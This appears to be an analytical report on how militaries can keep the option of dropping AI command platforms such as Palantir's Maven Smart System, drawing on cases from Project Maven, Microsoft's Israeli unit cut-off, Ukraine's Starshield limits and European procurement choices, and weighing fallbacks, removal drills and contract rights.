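| Project Maven, 2018 | Google | Help with a one-year-old project | Palantir stepped in soon afterwards | None published |
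| Israeli intelligence unit, 2025 | Microsoft | Cloud storage and AI services | 50 days from press report to cut-off | None, according to Israeli officials |
| Ukraine, March 2025 | US government | American intelligence | A temporary pause | Mainly support for strikes deep inside Russia |
| Ukraine, October 2026 | Disputed | Satellite links on fast drones | One night | Several missions, and slower drones afterwards |
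| Claude, 2026 | The Pentagon | A model, with prompts and workflows built on it | 220 days | No public measure |

### When a supplier leaves

Google withdrew from Project Maven after its employees protested against its work on military AI. CSIS notes that Palantir replaced Google shortly afterwards and has remained the project's main industrial partner. The Pentagon probably lost little in between, since analysts could still work without the project's algorithms. But Google's departure made room for Palantir, whose platform would now be much harder to replace than anything the project had in 2018.

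On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls. Its sources said the unit had collected them through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft said its standard terms prohibit such use and hired a law firm to review the claims (Microsoft, 2025). On 25 September, it cut off the unit's access to some services, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft blocks Israeli military’s access to some cloud services* (2025).

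In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the reviewers had examined the company's own accounts, documents and messages but not the unit's content, out of respect for customer privacy. They found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources knew things Microsoft could not see.

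Microsoft ran the cloud, so it could disable a service without knowing exactly what the customer did with it. Anthropic had no such control over Claude Gov. For a customer worried about a sudden cut-off, it therefore matters a great deal whose computers the software runs on.

The Israeli military's Unit 8200 had probably moved the recordings before Microsoft acted. A later Guardian report, excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, found that they appeared to have left the Netherlands within days of the first article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented.

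Lawfare reports that Israeli news outlets quoted military officials as saying the unit had expected the decision, backed up its data and suffered no damage. The officials had an obvious reason to play down the loss, but their account is plausible for the recordings, because many companies sell storage and customers can copy files between clouds. It is less convincing for the AI services. If analysts had used Microsoft's tools to search or translate the calls, they would have needed to find and test substitutes, and nobody has published how long any such replacement took.

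A newspaper report also gave the unit seven weeks' warning. If Microsoft had discovered the use on its own and acted the same day, the unit might have lost access to anything it had not already copied.

### When a government cuts off a partner

In March 2025 the United States paused military aid to Ukraine and some intelligence sharing. Reports at the time described the pause as "selective" and affecting mainly strikes deep inside Russia, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Сега's *Ограниченията на Starlink за Украйна паднаха* (2026).

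Ukraine stopped receiving information, but had no software to remove or data to move. This kind of loss is harder to prepare for than the loss of a storage service, because an intelligence unit can copy recorded calls before its supplier cuts it off but cannot copy intelligence that hasn't been collected yet. Old intelligence also loses value quickly, since troops and missile launchers move. Ukraine could only have made up the loss from its own sources or from other allies.

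A government that supplies intelligence can also exploit the recipient's dependence by threatening to stop. Сега reports that in October 2026 US intelligence agencies warned Ukraine's embassy that they would stop sharing intelligence at once if Kyiv attacked Russian energy facilities again. President Volodymyr Zelensky confirmed that the White House had given such a warning. Krasnolutska reports in *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after disruptions to military ops* that he also said the United States had several times failed to pass on early warnings of ballistic missiles.

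The restrictions on Starshield, the satellite service that Ukraine's drones use, began that same month. On the night of 13 to 14 October, terminals lost their connection when they moved faster than about 160 kilometres an hour, and some failed at 110. Crews had to abandon several missions that night, according to h.ua's *Білий дім наказав Пентагону обмежити Starshield для ЗСУ* (2026). *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports that some of Ukraine's most-used drones could fly at only half their previous speed. This was a serious problem for crews who use interceptor drones against Russia's jet-powered attack drones.

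Nobody has established publicly who ordered the limit, so a user in this position may not know whom to negotiate with. According to h.ua, Reuters cited two US officials and one Western official who said the White House had told the Pentagon to impose it. A senior US official responded that the president had never made such a request. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX supplies the service, said the US government owns and controls Starshield.

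It is also unclear when the disruption ended. Trump declared the problem solved on 22 October, but Ukrainian officials reported restrictions the next day, according to The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine’s drone warfare vulnerability* (2026). On 24 October Ukraine's defence ministry said connections were working at speeds of more than 400 kilometres an hour. In mid-November two soldiers told Cook that the limits were still in place, and Zelensky spoke of new disruptions. Zelensky said SpaceX had denied restricting anything and blamed a technical fault, but he did not believe this explanation.

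Starshield kept working throughout for people who were standing still. So a supplier or government can do a lot of damage without switching a service off, and can more easily deny it.

### NATO as a customer

European governments had these events in mind when they looked again at MSS. *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* (Rozouvan, 2025) reports that NATO bought the system in six months, one of the fastest purchases in the alliance's history, without considering rival bids. A representative of NATO's military headquarters said that Maven was already "active and proven" in nine member countries.

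NATO bought Maven before it had officially compared the system with other products at its 2025 interoperability exercise. Maven was only due to be demonstrated there, for what an official called technical reasons. NATO then tested the system extensively over the rest of the year and in a large exercise in spring 2026.

*Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that the system reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026. It had met all the requirements of NATO's operations command and received full security accreditation for classified networks. The purchase took six months and was completed in March 2025, so the whole process lasted about 21 months. Parts of the system were in use much earlier, but this timeline suggests that replacing it could also be slow. A successor that fewer members already used could easily take longer.

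The price is uncertain. The Vanguard USA's *Palantir says NATO battlefield AI has no kill switch* (2026) notes that Euronews reported a tender worth €480 million, while another outlet said that neither side had disclosed the value. The Euronews report may be a mix-up, because its figure resembles the original $480 million ceiling of the Pentagon's contract and a tender does not fit a purchase from a single source.

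Colonel Arnel David, the US Army officer who directs NATO's Maven task force, says that NATO owns its version and keeps its data on its own servers. If so, Palantir's claim that it has no "kill switch" is credible. Software on NATO's servers should keep running even if the company stops supporting it, unlike Starshield, where each connection passes through satellites that someone else operates. But NATO still relies on outsiders for other things.

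| Part of the system | What NATO can control | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and stored data | Both, according to David | New intelligence, which member states can withhold |
| Daily operation | Whether Palantir's staff take part, according to Palantir | Skilled staff to replace them |
| Language models | Which of the supported models to use | New versions from developers such as Mistral and Meta |
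| Updates | When to install them | Palantir, to write and deliver them |
| The right to use the software | Little, once a licence has ended | Palantir, to renew it |

NATO has not published the contract, so the rows on updates and on the right to use the software describe how such arrangements usually work.

If Palantir stopped sending updates on 1 January, NATO's staff would notice nothing on 2 January. After some months, a member country might change the format of its radar data, and someone would have to repair the connection without Palantir's engineers. If a security hole were then found in the software, NATO would have to leave it open, patch it without the supplier's help or disconnect the system. Even if the American government could not access NATO's servers, it might still be able to order an American company to stop supplying patches.

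Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's European business, told Gray that customers can operate the software entirely without the company and that many do. AWP's *Deutsche Bundeswehr setzt nicht auf Palantir-Software*, however, reports that Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who leads cyber operations for the German armed forces, said Palantir's employees were operating the software at NATO in April 2026. NATO may be able to operate it without them, but no trial of this appears to be public.

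The language models are probably the easiest part to replace, since NATO's version already supports models from a French supplier as well as an American one. The applications would be harder to replace, and David said that NATO had added more than 50 of them during 2025.

NATO's top commander, the American general Alexus Grynkewich, told Reuters he had yet to find anything else that could combine such diverse data so flexibly. He may well be right about the software, but his praise does not address the Europeans' fear of a quarrel with the US government.

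### Switzerland and Germany

The Swiss army considered Palantir's software and decided against it. *Wie hartnäckig Palantir die Schweiz umwarb* (Fichter, Meyer and colleagues, 2025), which draws on 59 requests under Switzerland's freedom of information law, reports that the company courted federal agencies for seven years and that they turned it down at least nine times. In 2020 Palantir bid to supply an IT system for military intelligence, but its offer failed a mandatory requirement that the procurement office will not name.

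In June 2024 Mosley approached the head of the Swiss army at a conference in Singapore and offered a demonstration. The army staff then wrote an internal report of about 20 pages, which reached the army chief that December. The authors called the software's performance "impressive" but advised the army to consider alternatives. They feared that Switzerland would depend more on an American supplier and lose control of its data. They thought it unclear who would have access, and that the US government and its intelligence services might be able to read sensitive material. They also worried that statistical connections might wrongly draw attention to innocent people.

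Palantir has said that such a data leak is technically impossible. The Swiss defence ministry described the army's wording as a precautionary weighing of risks, so the report is not evidence that a leak has ever happened. The two sides may also be answering different questions, since a person with access to the software, or under legal pressure, could send data abroad even if the software cannot do so by itself.

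Palantir sued the magazine Republik, which published the findings, to make it print 23 replies. A Zurich court rejected 22 of them, according to the Financial Times' *Palantir loses legal challenge against Swiss investigative magazine*. The judges found that most of the disputed passages were interpretations or value judgements, which do not give a company a right to reply. They allowed one reply, about the origins of the company's Foundry platform, and Palantir welcomed the confirmation that it had a right to reply. The court did not decide whether Palantir's software is safe.

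British MPs cited the Swiss report when they called for tougher checks on Palantir's government contracts (TechRepublic, *UK Government Urged to Review Palantir Contracts After Swiss Security Report*, 2025). By then the British defence ministry had signed a three-year agreement with the company.

Germany faced a harder decision, because it belongs to NATO and has to fight alongside forces that use MSS. In April 2026 Daum said that the armed forces were interested in the software's capabilities, but he called it "simply inconceivable at the moment" to give a company's staff access to the national database, Reuters reported.

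Palantir replied that it could rule out outside interference by installing the software on a network with no internet connection. It also warned that staying outside Maven would make it harder for Germany to work with its allies. The German military answered that its own choice would connect to NATO's systems without trouble, according to the Turkish report *Alman ordusundan ABD'li Palantir'e "veri güvenliği" engeli*.

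An isolated network would protect against threats from outside, but Daum was worried about people inside. Mosley's offer to use only cleared citizens of the customer's country does not meet this objection either, since they would still work for a company. Palantir's strongest answer is that the Germans could run the software themselves. They would need enough trained people of their own to do so, and would need them for a European product too. Otherwise, engineers from a German or French firm would have the access that Daum wants to deny to Palantir's engineers.

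In April the German military had three candidates, Almato and Orcrist from Germany and ChapsVision from France. By September it was surveying offers from 30 companies for battlefield software and planned to introduce a product in 2027, according to *Bundeswehr plant 2027 Einführung von Palantir-Alternative* (2026). It is unclear whether this was the same project or a related one.

Reuters' *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence* quotes a person familiar with the German shortlist, who said that none of the products would match Palantir's, but that they would be good enough and should achieve about 80 per cent of what is needed within a year. That figure is hard to judge without knowing what is missing. A headquarters could probably manage without a fifth of its reporting tools, but if the missing fifth were the connection to allied targeting data,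 the Germans would have the problem Palantir warned of.

Germany also still depends partly on MSS. Daum said that his forces use NATO's version and see its output. They would lose this access if NATO lost the system, but they would keep their own database and software.

France is developing a platform called Arcadia with several suppliers and hopes to have a version in the field by mid-2027. Derk Boswijk, the Dutch minister for arms procurement, told Reuters that Europe has plenty of knowledge in this area but it is "very fragmented". Lieutenant General Christian Freuding, who leads the German army, said that making different platforms work together is one of the open questions.

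Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, has been less diplomatic than Mosley. On 27 November 2026 he told European journalists that the people in charge of innovation policy were either incompetent or unwilling to make difficult decisions, according to *Palantir’s clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty* (Oren, 2026). Mosley still hopes to win Germany over with software that he argues is proven in battle and works today.

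### Refusing early or leaving late

Karp and Mosley have a point, because a force that refuses MSS and waits for a European product works with something worse in the meantime. A force that buys MSS and later has to replace it works well for years and then badly for a while. Which force loses more depends on how long the European product lags behind, how likely a forced replacement is and how long it would take.

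The table below uses invented numbers to compare the two. In it, the European product does 80 per cent of the work until it catches up, and a force forced to stop using MSS can do 40 per cent until it has a replacement. Losses are in months of full work.

| European product lags for | Forced replacement takes | Loss from refusing | Loss if forced to leave | Refusing is better if the chance of being forced out exceeds |
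|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 18 months | 2.4 | 10.8 | 22% |
| 2 years | 18 months | 4.8 | 10.8 | 44% |
| 2 years | 6 months | 4.8 | 3.6 | Never |
| 5 years | 18 months | 12 | 10.8 | Never |

Refusal makes most sense if a decent alternative is close and leaving would be slow. The German estimate of 80 per cent within a year, if it holds, would fit that description. If the European products stay behind for five years, a government would do better on these numbers to buy MSS, even if it knew it would lose the system one day.

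The comparison treats every month as equally important, which favours buying. A government that uses access as leverage is most likely to cut it off during a crisis, as the warnings to Ukraine suggest, and a month of poor targeting then could do far more harm than a year of poor targeting in peacetime. But wartime is also when a force would suffer most from having software weaker than MSS.

Refusal is also easier to reverse. Germany could still buy MSS, and NATO's experience suggests that the purchase might take months, though training and accreditation would take longer. The Netherlands, which already uses some Palantir software, wants a European alternative within two years. Like Germany, it has to find a product, but it also has to move whatever it has built on Palantir's software. The Financial Times reports that Danish officials have also said they want to uncouple from the company.

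These cases are too few and too different to show how long a withdrawal from MSS would take. A cloud store, a satellite link, a stream of intelligence and a language model are each easier to describe than a platform that combines them. Most accounts of the losses come from people with a reason to exaggerate or hide them. The cases became public because of disputes, and an army that replaced a supplier without trouble would probably not have made the news.

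None of these organisations has yet given up a whole command platform after years of wide use. The Netherlands may come closest if it meets its two-year target and publishes what the change cost.

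## What would keep withdrawal possible, and at what cost?

An armed force that may one day have to stop using a system like MSS must prepare while the system still works well. Preparation is hard to justify then, because it takes money and staff away from something users like. Some measures require little more than a contract clause, while others amount to running a second command system.

### Several models on one platform

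The Pentagon has put most of its effort into having more than one approved language model. CSIS explains that users of the commercial version of Palantir's software choose a model for each task from a catalogue. On classified networks, users had little choice while Claude was the only language model. With two or more approved models, an administrator can move a workflow to another if the first fails or its supplier withdraws it.

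Michael told Vincent and other reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". He said soldiers would have been stuck with that model if it had fallen behind its rivals. In June 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures so they could quickly adopt models from several vendors.

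A civilian example suggests that a shared platform makes a model's removal easier to reverse. After Trump's order, the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, announced that it was removing Anthropic from its AI platform, USAi.gov. Harris and Cho report that it restored the company after a judge blocked the order a month later. But restoring access to a chatbot is much simpler than restoring workflows.

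A spare model is useful only if staff keep their workflows running on it. Suppose a headquarters has 500 workflows, each takes two hours to test on one model, and every model gets a new version each month that must be tested again. Testing two spares would take 2,000 hours a month, which is the work of about 12 full-time staff. If the headquarters tested them on only its 50 most important workflows, it would need 200 hours a month, or little more than one full-time person.

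The Pentagon's contract terms may also reduce the number of backup suppliers. In the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy of 9 January, Hegseth gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services. A supplier that refuses the clause cannot serve as a backup.

### The platform underneath

Having several models does not reduce dependence on the platform, and may increase it. Staff with only one model may write their tools directly for it, while staff with three have good reason to use the platform's own tools, which can send a request to any of the three models. The models then become easier to replace, but replacing the platform requires more rebuilding.

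Connecting other companies' software to MSS also gives the user a wider choice of detection software, but each connection would have to be rebuilt in another system. CSIS describes a Palantir blog post from March 2026 in which MSS imported detections from an outside AI system, and Palantir's agents then answered questions about them.

Michael promised that the department would never again be "single-threaded with any one model". He does not appear to have made the same promise about platforms, and the Pentagon has been turning MSS into a permanent programme. The equivalent measure would be a second approved platform with its own data feeds, permissions and trained users. If it cost only a tenth of the $1.5 billion the Pentagon requested for expanding MSS in 2027, that would be $150 million a year.

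A cheaper precaution is for each command to store copies of its most valuable material outside MSS: its prompts, a plain description of what every workflow does, and a set of test questions with known answers. A new supplier would still have to rebuild the workflows, but its engineers would know what each one was meant to do and could test whether it worked.

Concentrating on one platform has advantages. The Pentagon could replace Claude without taking away the shared map because MSS stayed in place, and one well-tested platform may be easier to defend against hackers than three. These are good reasons to keep the platform stable, but relying on a single platform also means that losing it would do more damage.

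### Open interfaces and contract rights

In the January strategy, Hegseth demanded open interfaces and documentation so that the armed forces could replace parts "at commercial velocity". This should make it easier to drop a part's supplier. It is less clear whether it will help the armed forces replace MSS, which many of the parts connect to.

An office could check compliance by giving the documentation to a rival's engineers and asking them to connect one radar feed without Palantir's help. If they can't, the documentation is inadequate. The test would take a few engineers and a secure copy of the system.

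Hegseth also gave every part of the department 30 days to deliver a catalogue of its data, interfaces and means of access. His aim was to open more data to AI, but engineers could also use the catalogue to list the connections a replacement system would need.

Contract rights should cover the data, the description that links it, the permissions, and the workflows that users have built. The contract should also require the supplier to keep the service running during a changeover at a price agreed in advance. A buyer can get these terms most cheaply while several companies are competing for the contract. NATO, which bought its version without considering rival bids, probably had less leverage. Even a good clause can fail if nobody has tested the export.

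In *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)*, the White House budget office (OMB) has already told civilian agencies to avoid "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor". According to JD Supra, it recommended contract terms on knowledge transfer, moving data and models, licensing and transparent pricing.

These rules almost certainly do not cover MSS. The memo excludes the intelligence community and exempts national security systems, as the law firm Covington (2025) explains. Civilian agencies therefore have more formal protection against lock-in than a military headquarters buying software to choose targets. The Pentagon can still use the same clauses, and its recent activity matches many of the requirements, according to Federal Budget IQ.

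For national security systems, the June memorandum orders agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system their people depend on. Like Palantir's assurance to the Europeans, the order covers a sudden shutdown but not a lapsed licence or an end to updates.

### Fallbacks and exercises

A staff that loses MSS in the middle of a battle must switch to another way of working within minutes. Spare models and contract rights take longer than that to use, so only a maintained fallback helps immediately. Someone has to keep the approvals, data connections and instructions for any fallback up to date.

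A manual fallback does not need to be as fast as MSS. A command could decide, for example, that it must be able to process 30 urgent targets a day by hand, and train enough people to do so. If each of the 11 combatant commands kept a team of 20 and gave it one day of practice a month, the practice would take 2,640 working days a year, or about 11 full-time posts. That is a small amount of staff time for the department, though the team members would often be the people commanders could least spare.

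The January strategy makes such a fallback harder to protect. Hegseth wrote that decisions about future funding and which capabilities to retire would depend "principally" on measures of how much people use AI systems and how those systems affect missions. A backup system is seldom used until the main one fails, so its usage figures make it look unwanted. The department could solve this by judging backups on whether they work when tested.

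Regular exercises without the system would show whether a fallback works and slow the loss of skill. But here too the strategy provides the wrong incentive, because exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate AI" go to the Pentagon's cost-assessment director for a funding review. An exercise that used MSS for nine days and switched it off on the tenth would presumably pass, but an officer who wanted to practise a full week of manual targeting might worry about losing funding.

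Switching MSS off for one training day in ten would reduce training time with the system by a tenth. The commander would learn how many targets the staff could process without it, how many mistakes they made and which tasks stopped. An unannounced shutdown would give a more realistic result, since a staff that knows the date can print out everything it needs the night before.

### Removal drills

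A removal drill tests whether engineers can take a system out and replace it, while an exercise tests whether people can work without it. In a drill, engineers would block the old model or platform on a test copy at a recorded time, connect the replacement, and run tasks with known answers until the results were as good as before. They would also write down everything that broke.

The drill's most useful results are the recovery time and the amount of work lost during recovery. Suppose output falls to 40 per cent of normal when a model is removed and rises steadily to 100 per cent over ten weeks. The average shortfall is 30 per cent, so the staff loses three weeks of work. If what the engineers learn from the drill cuts the recovery to four weeks, the staff would lose only 1.2 weeks of work in a real removal.

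Drills would also reduce the guesswork about whether a change takes minutes or 18 months. No results from such a drill on MSS appear to be public. Two pieces of legislation could help, although Congress wrote neither for this purpose. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) reports that the defence policy act for fiscal year 2026 created a task force for AI "sandboxes", isolated environments where staff can experiment without affecting live systems. Engineers could hold drills in these sandboxes if they contained realistic copies of the data and workflows.

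The other is a proposal in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee text from May 2026. It would require the Pentagon's AI office to measure how long it takes to evaluate, authorise, deploy and update AI systems on shared platforms, and to report to Congress annually from 2027 to 2030. These would be the first regular official figures on part of the replacement time. But they would not cover the period after deployment, when users may need weeks to regain their previous performance.

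A drill needs a secure copy of the system, licences for the replacement and the time of engineers who are already in short supply. A force could start with one model and a few workflows, then try a whole platform once every few years. It would have to keep most of the results secret, because an enemy could use them to learn how long a headquarters takes to recover.

### Review dates

Organisations often keep a system because nobody has a reason to reopen the decision. With a review date, permission to use the system expires unless an official can show that the system is still worth using. Authority to operate already expires in this way, but the officials who renew it check whether the system is secure, not whether it improves decisions.

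The closest requirement in current law is in the 2026 act, which gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to finish a standard framework for assessing AI models and until January 2028 to assess every major AI system with it. A system counts as major if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, so MSS qualifies easily. Congress set no performance thresholds, as Basumallik and colleagues point out, so a system could do badly in its assessment and stay in service.

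The House subcommittee's text would go further and require "processes and timelines for periodic review" of approved systems that influence the use of force. Twice a year until the end of 2032, the Pentagon would tell Congress which systems it had approved, restricted or suspended. It would not have to suspend anything while it wrote the new policy.

The June memorandum directs agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. An agency can grant an exception for no more than a year and must report it to the White House within 30 days. The agency might therefore have only a year to find a substitute, which makes a forced exit from a supplier more likely.

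Reviews cost less than spare systems, but they can become a formality. An official who knows that a command has no other way to work will almost always approve another year of use, whatever the evidence, so a review is worth little without a fallback. Expiry dates also need some flexibility, such as a 90-day extension, so that permission does not lapse in the middle of a campaign.

### What Congress and allies may add

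| Rule | Relevant requirement | Does it cover MSS? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January AI strategy | Replaceable parts and current models | Yes | In force |
| OMB procurement memo | Portable data and models, knowledge transfer | Almost certainly not | In force |
| Defence policy act for 2026 | Assessment of major AI systems | Yes | Due by January 2028 |
| June presidential memorandum | Several vendors, no remote shutdown | Yes | In force |
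| House bill for 2027 | Faster approvals, periodic reviews | Probably | Passed by the House |
| Senate bill for 2027 | Competition and interoperability | Probably | Passed by committee only |

None of these clearly requires a fallback, an exercise without AI or a removal drill. The House subcommittee's text calls for "operational resilience", which the Pentagon could interpret to include all three or none of them. The text would also let the Pentagon use any of its main budget accounts for every stage of a program's life, including retirement. At present, officials may find it easier to get money for new software than for removing old software in an orderly way.

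The Senate committee's version deals more directly with lock-in. It would require the Pentagon to buy AI and cloud services competitively, give priority to technology that works with several vendors, and stop contractors from training commercial products on Pentagon information. This description comes from the *Executive Summary of the FY 27 NDAA* by the office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-wrote the proposal behind these requirements.

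An earlier bill on the same subject suggests how far the rules might reach. The Office of Rep. Fallon's *Protecting AI and Cloud in Defense Competition Act* (2025) calls for technology that allows "data, application, and program portability" between cloud providers. If the final law used this wording, it would protect users' applications as well as their records. The bill would apply to cloud, data-infrastructure and AI-model companies with at least $50 million in defence contracts in any of the previous five years, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for certain requirements relating to cloud, data infrastructure*. Palantir would probably meet that threshold. It is unclear how much of the bill's wording the Senate committee kept.

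By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the 2027 defense authorization bill, but only the Senate committee had approved the Senate version, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). A month later, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) warned of a growing risk that the Pentagon would spend the whole year on a continuing resolution, which usually holds spending near the previous year's level and blocks new projects. That could slow the expansion of MSS, but it could also prevent the department from starting to pay for a backup.

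Allies have few general rules for keeping withdrawal possible. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. Governments have instead set conditions on particular purchases, such as Poland's demand for full control of its data. There appears to be no public allied rule that requires militaries to practice removing a system or to maintain a fallback.

### The case against paying

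These measures all take time from other work. Testing spare models leaves engineers less time to improve the main one, and practising manual targeting leaves soldiers less time to get better at using MSS. A force that devoted a tenth of its effort to backups could fall behind a rival that devoted none. Hegseth argues in the strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and he sees military AI as a race that will continue for the foreseeable future.

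The argument for adopting a better model immediately is stronger in war, because delay can get people killed. If the model could help a headquarters find missile launchers this week, a commander would not want to wait while staff tested it on 500 workflows and updated the manual procedure.

A good engineer might also prefer to make MSS itself more reliable. Extra servers, a second network connection and local copies of the data would prevent many failures and let users keep the tools they know. A manual method that delivers a fifth of the normal output may not justify the same spending. If withdrawal is easy, political leaders may also drop a supplier over a minor quarrel, and companies that expect this may charge more.

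Whether preparation is worthwhile depends on how much it costs and how likely a forced exit is. As a rough illustration using the last section's invented numbers, if preparation shortens a forced replacement from 18 months to six, the loss falls from 10.8 months of full work to 3.6, a reduction of 7.2 months.

| Share of each year's work spent on preparation | Yearly cost in months of work | Worth paying if the yearly chance of a forced exit exceeds |
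|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.12 | 1.7% |
| 3% | 0.36 | 5% |
| 10% | 1.2 | 17% |

For language models, a yearly chance of interruption above 5 per cent seems plausible. Besides the order against Claude, Harris and Cho describe a second interruption in 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The company disabled both for all customers in response, and the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. An ally that had built its planning around either model could have lost it for more than two weeks because of a decision in Washington that had nothing to do with the ally.

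The chance of being forced off a whole platform is much harder to estimate, because there is no public example of it. The loss would be greater, but so would the cost of keeping a complete second platform. Smaller measures, such as contract rights, copies of prompts and a day of each exercise without MSS, are therefore easier to justify than a second platform. They could well take less than 1 per cent of a command's work.

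Making MSS sturdier deals well with technical failure, which is one reason for leaving it. Extra servers would keep the system running through a power cut or a damaged cable, but they would help little if an enemy had tampered with the software, because each server would run the same corrupted copy. The force would then need to stop using MSS at once and work with something that did not share its code. Sturdier hardware would not settle a dispute with a supplier either, but disputes usually give more warning, so an approved alternative and good contract rights might be enough.

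The remaining reason to withdraw a system is a finding that it does harm. If an inquiry concluded that a function of MSS had led staff to attack civilians, commanders would need to switch off that function while keeping the map and the data feeds. Extra servers would only keep the harmful function available. The table above leaves out this case because it treats lost work as a drawback, which assumes the work was worth doing. A commander without a fallback would have to stop most targeting or keep using a function known to be dangerous, and in a war many would keep using it.
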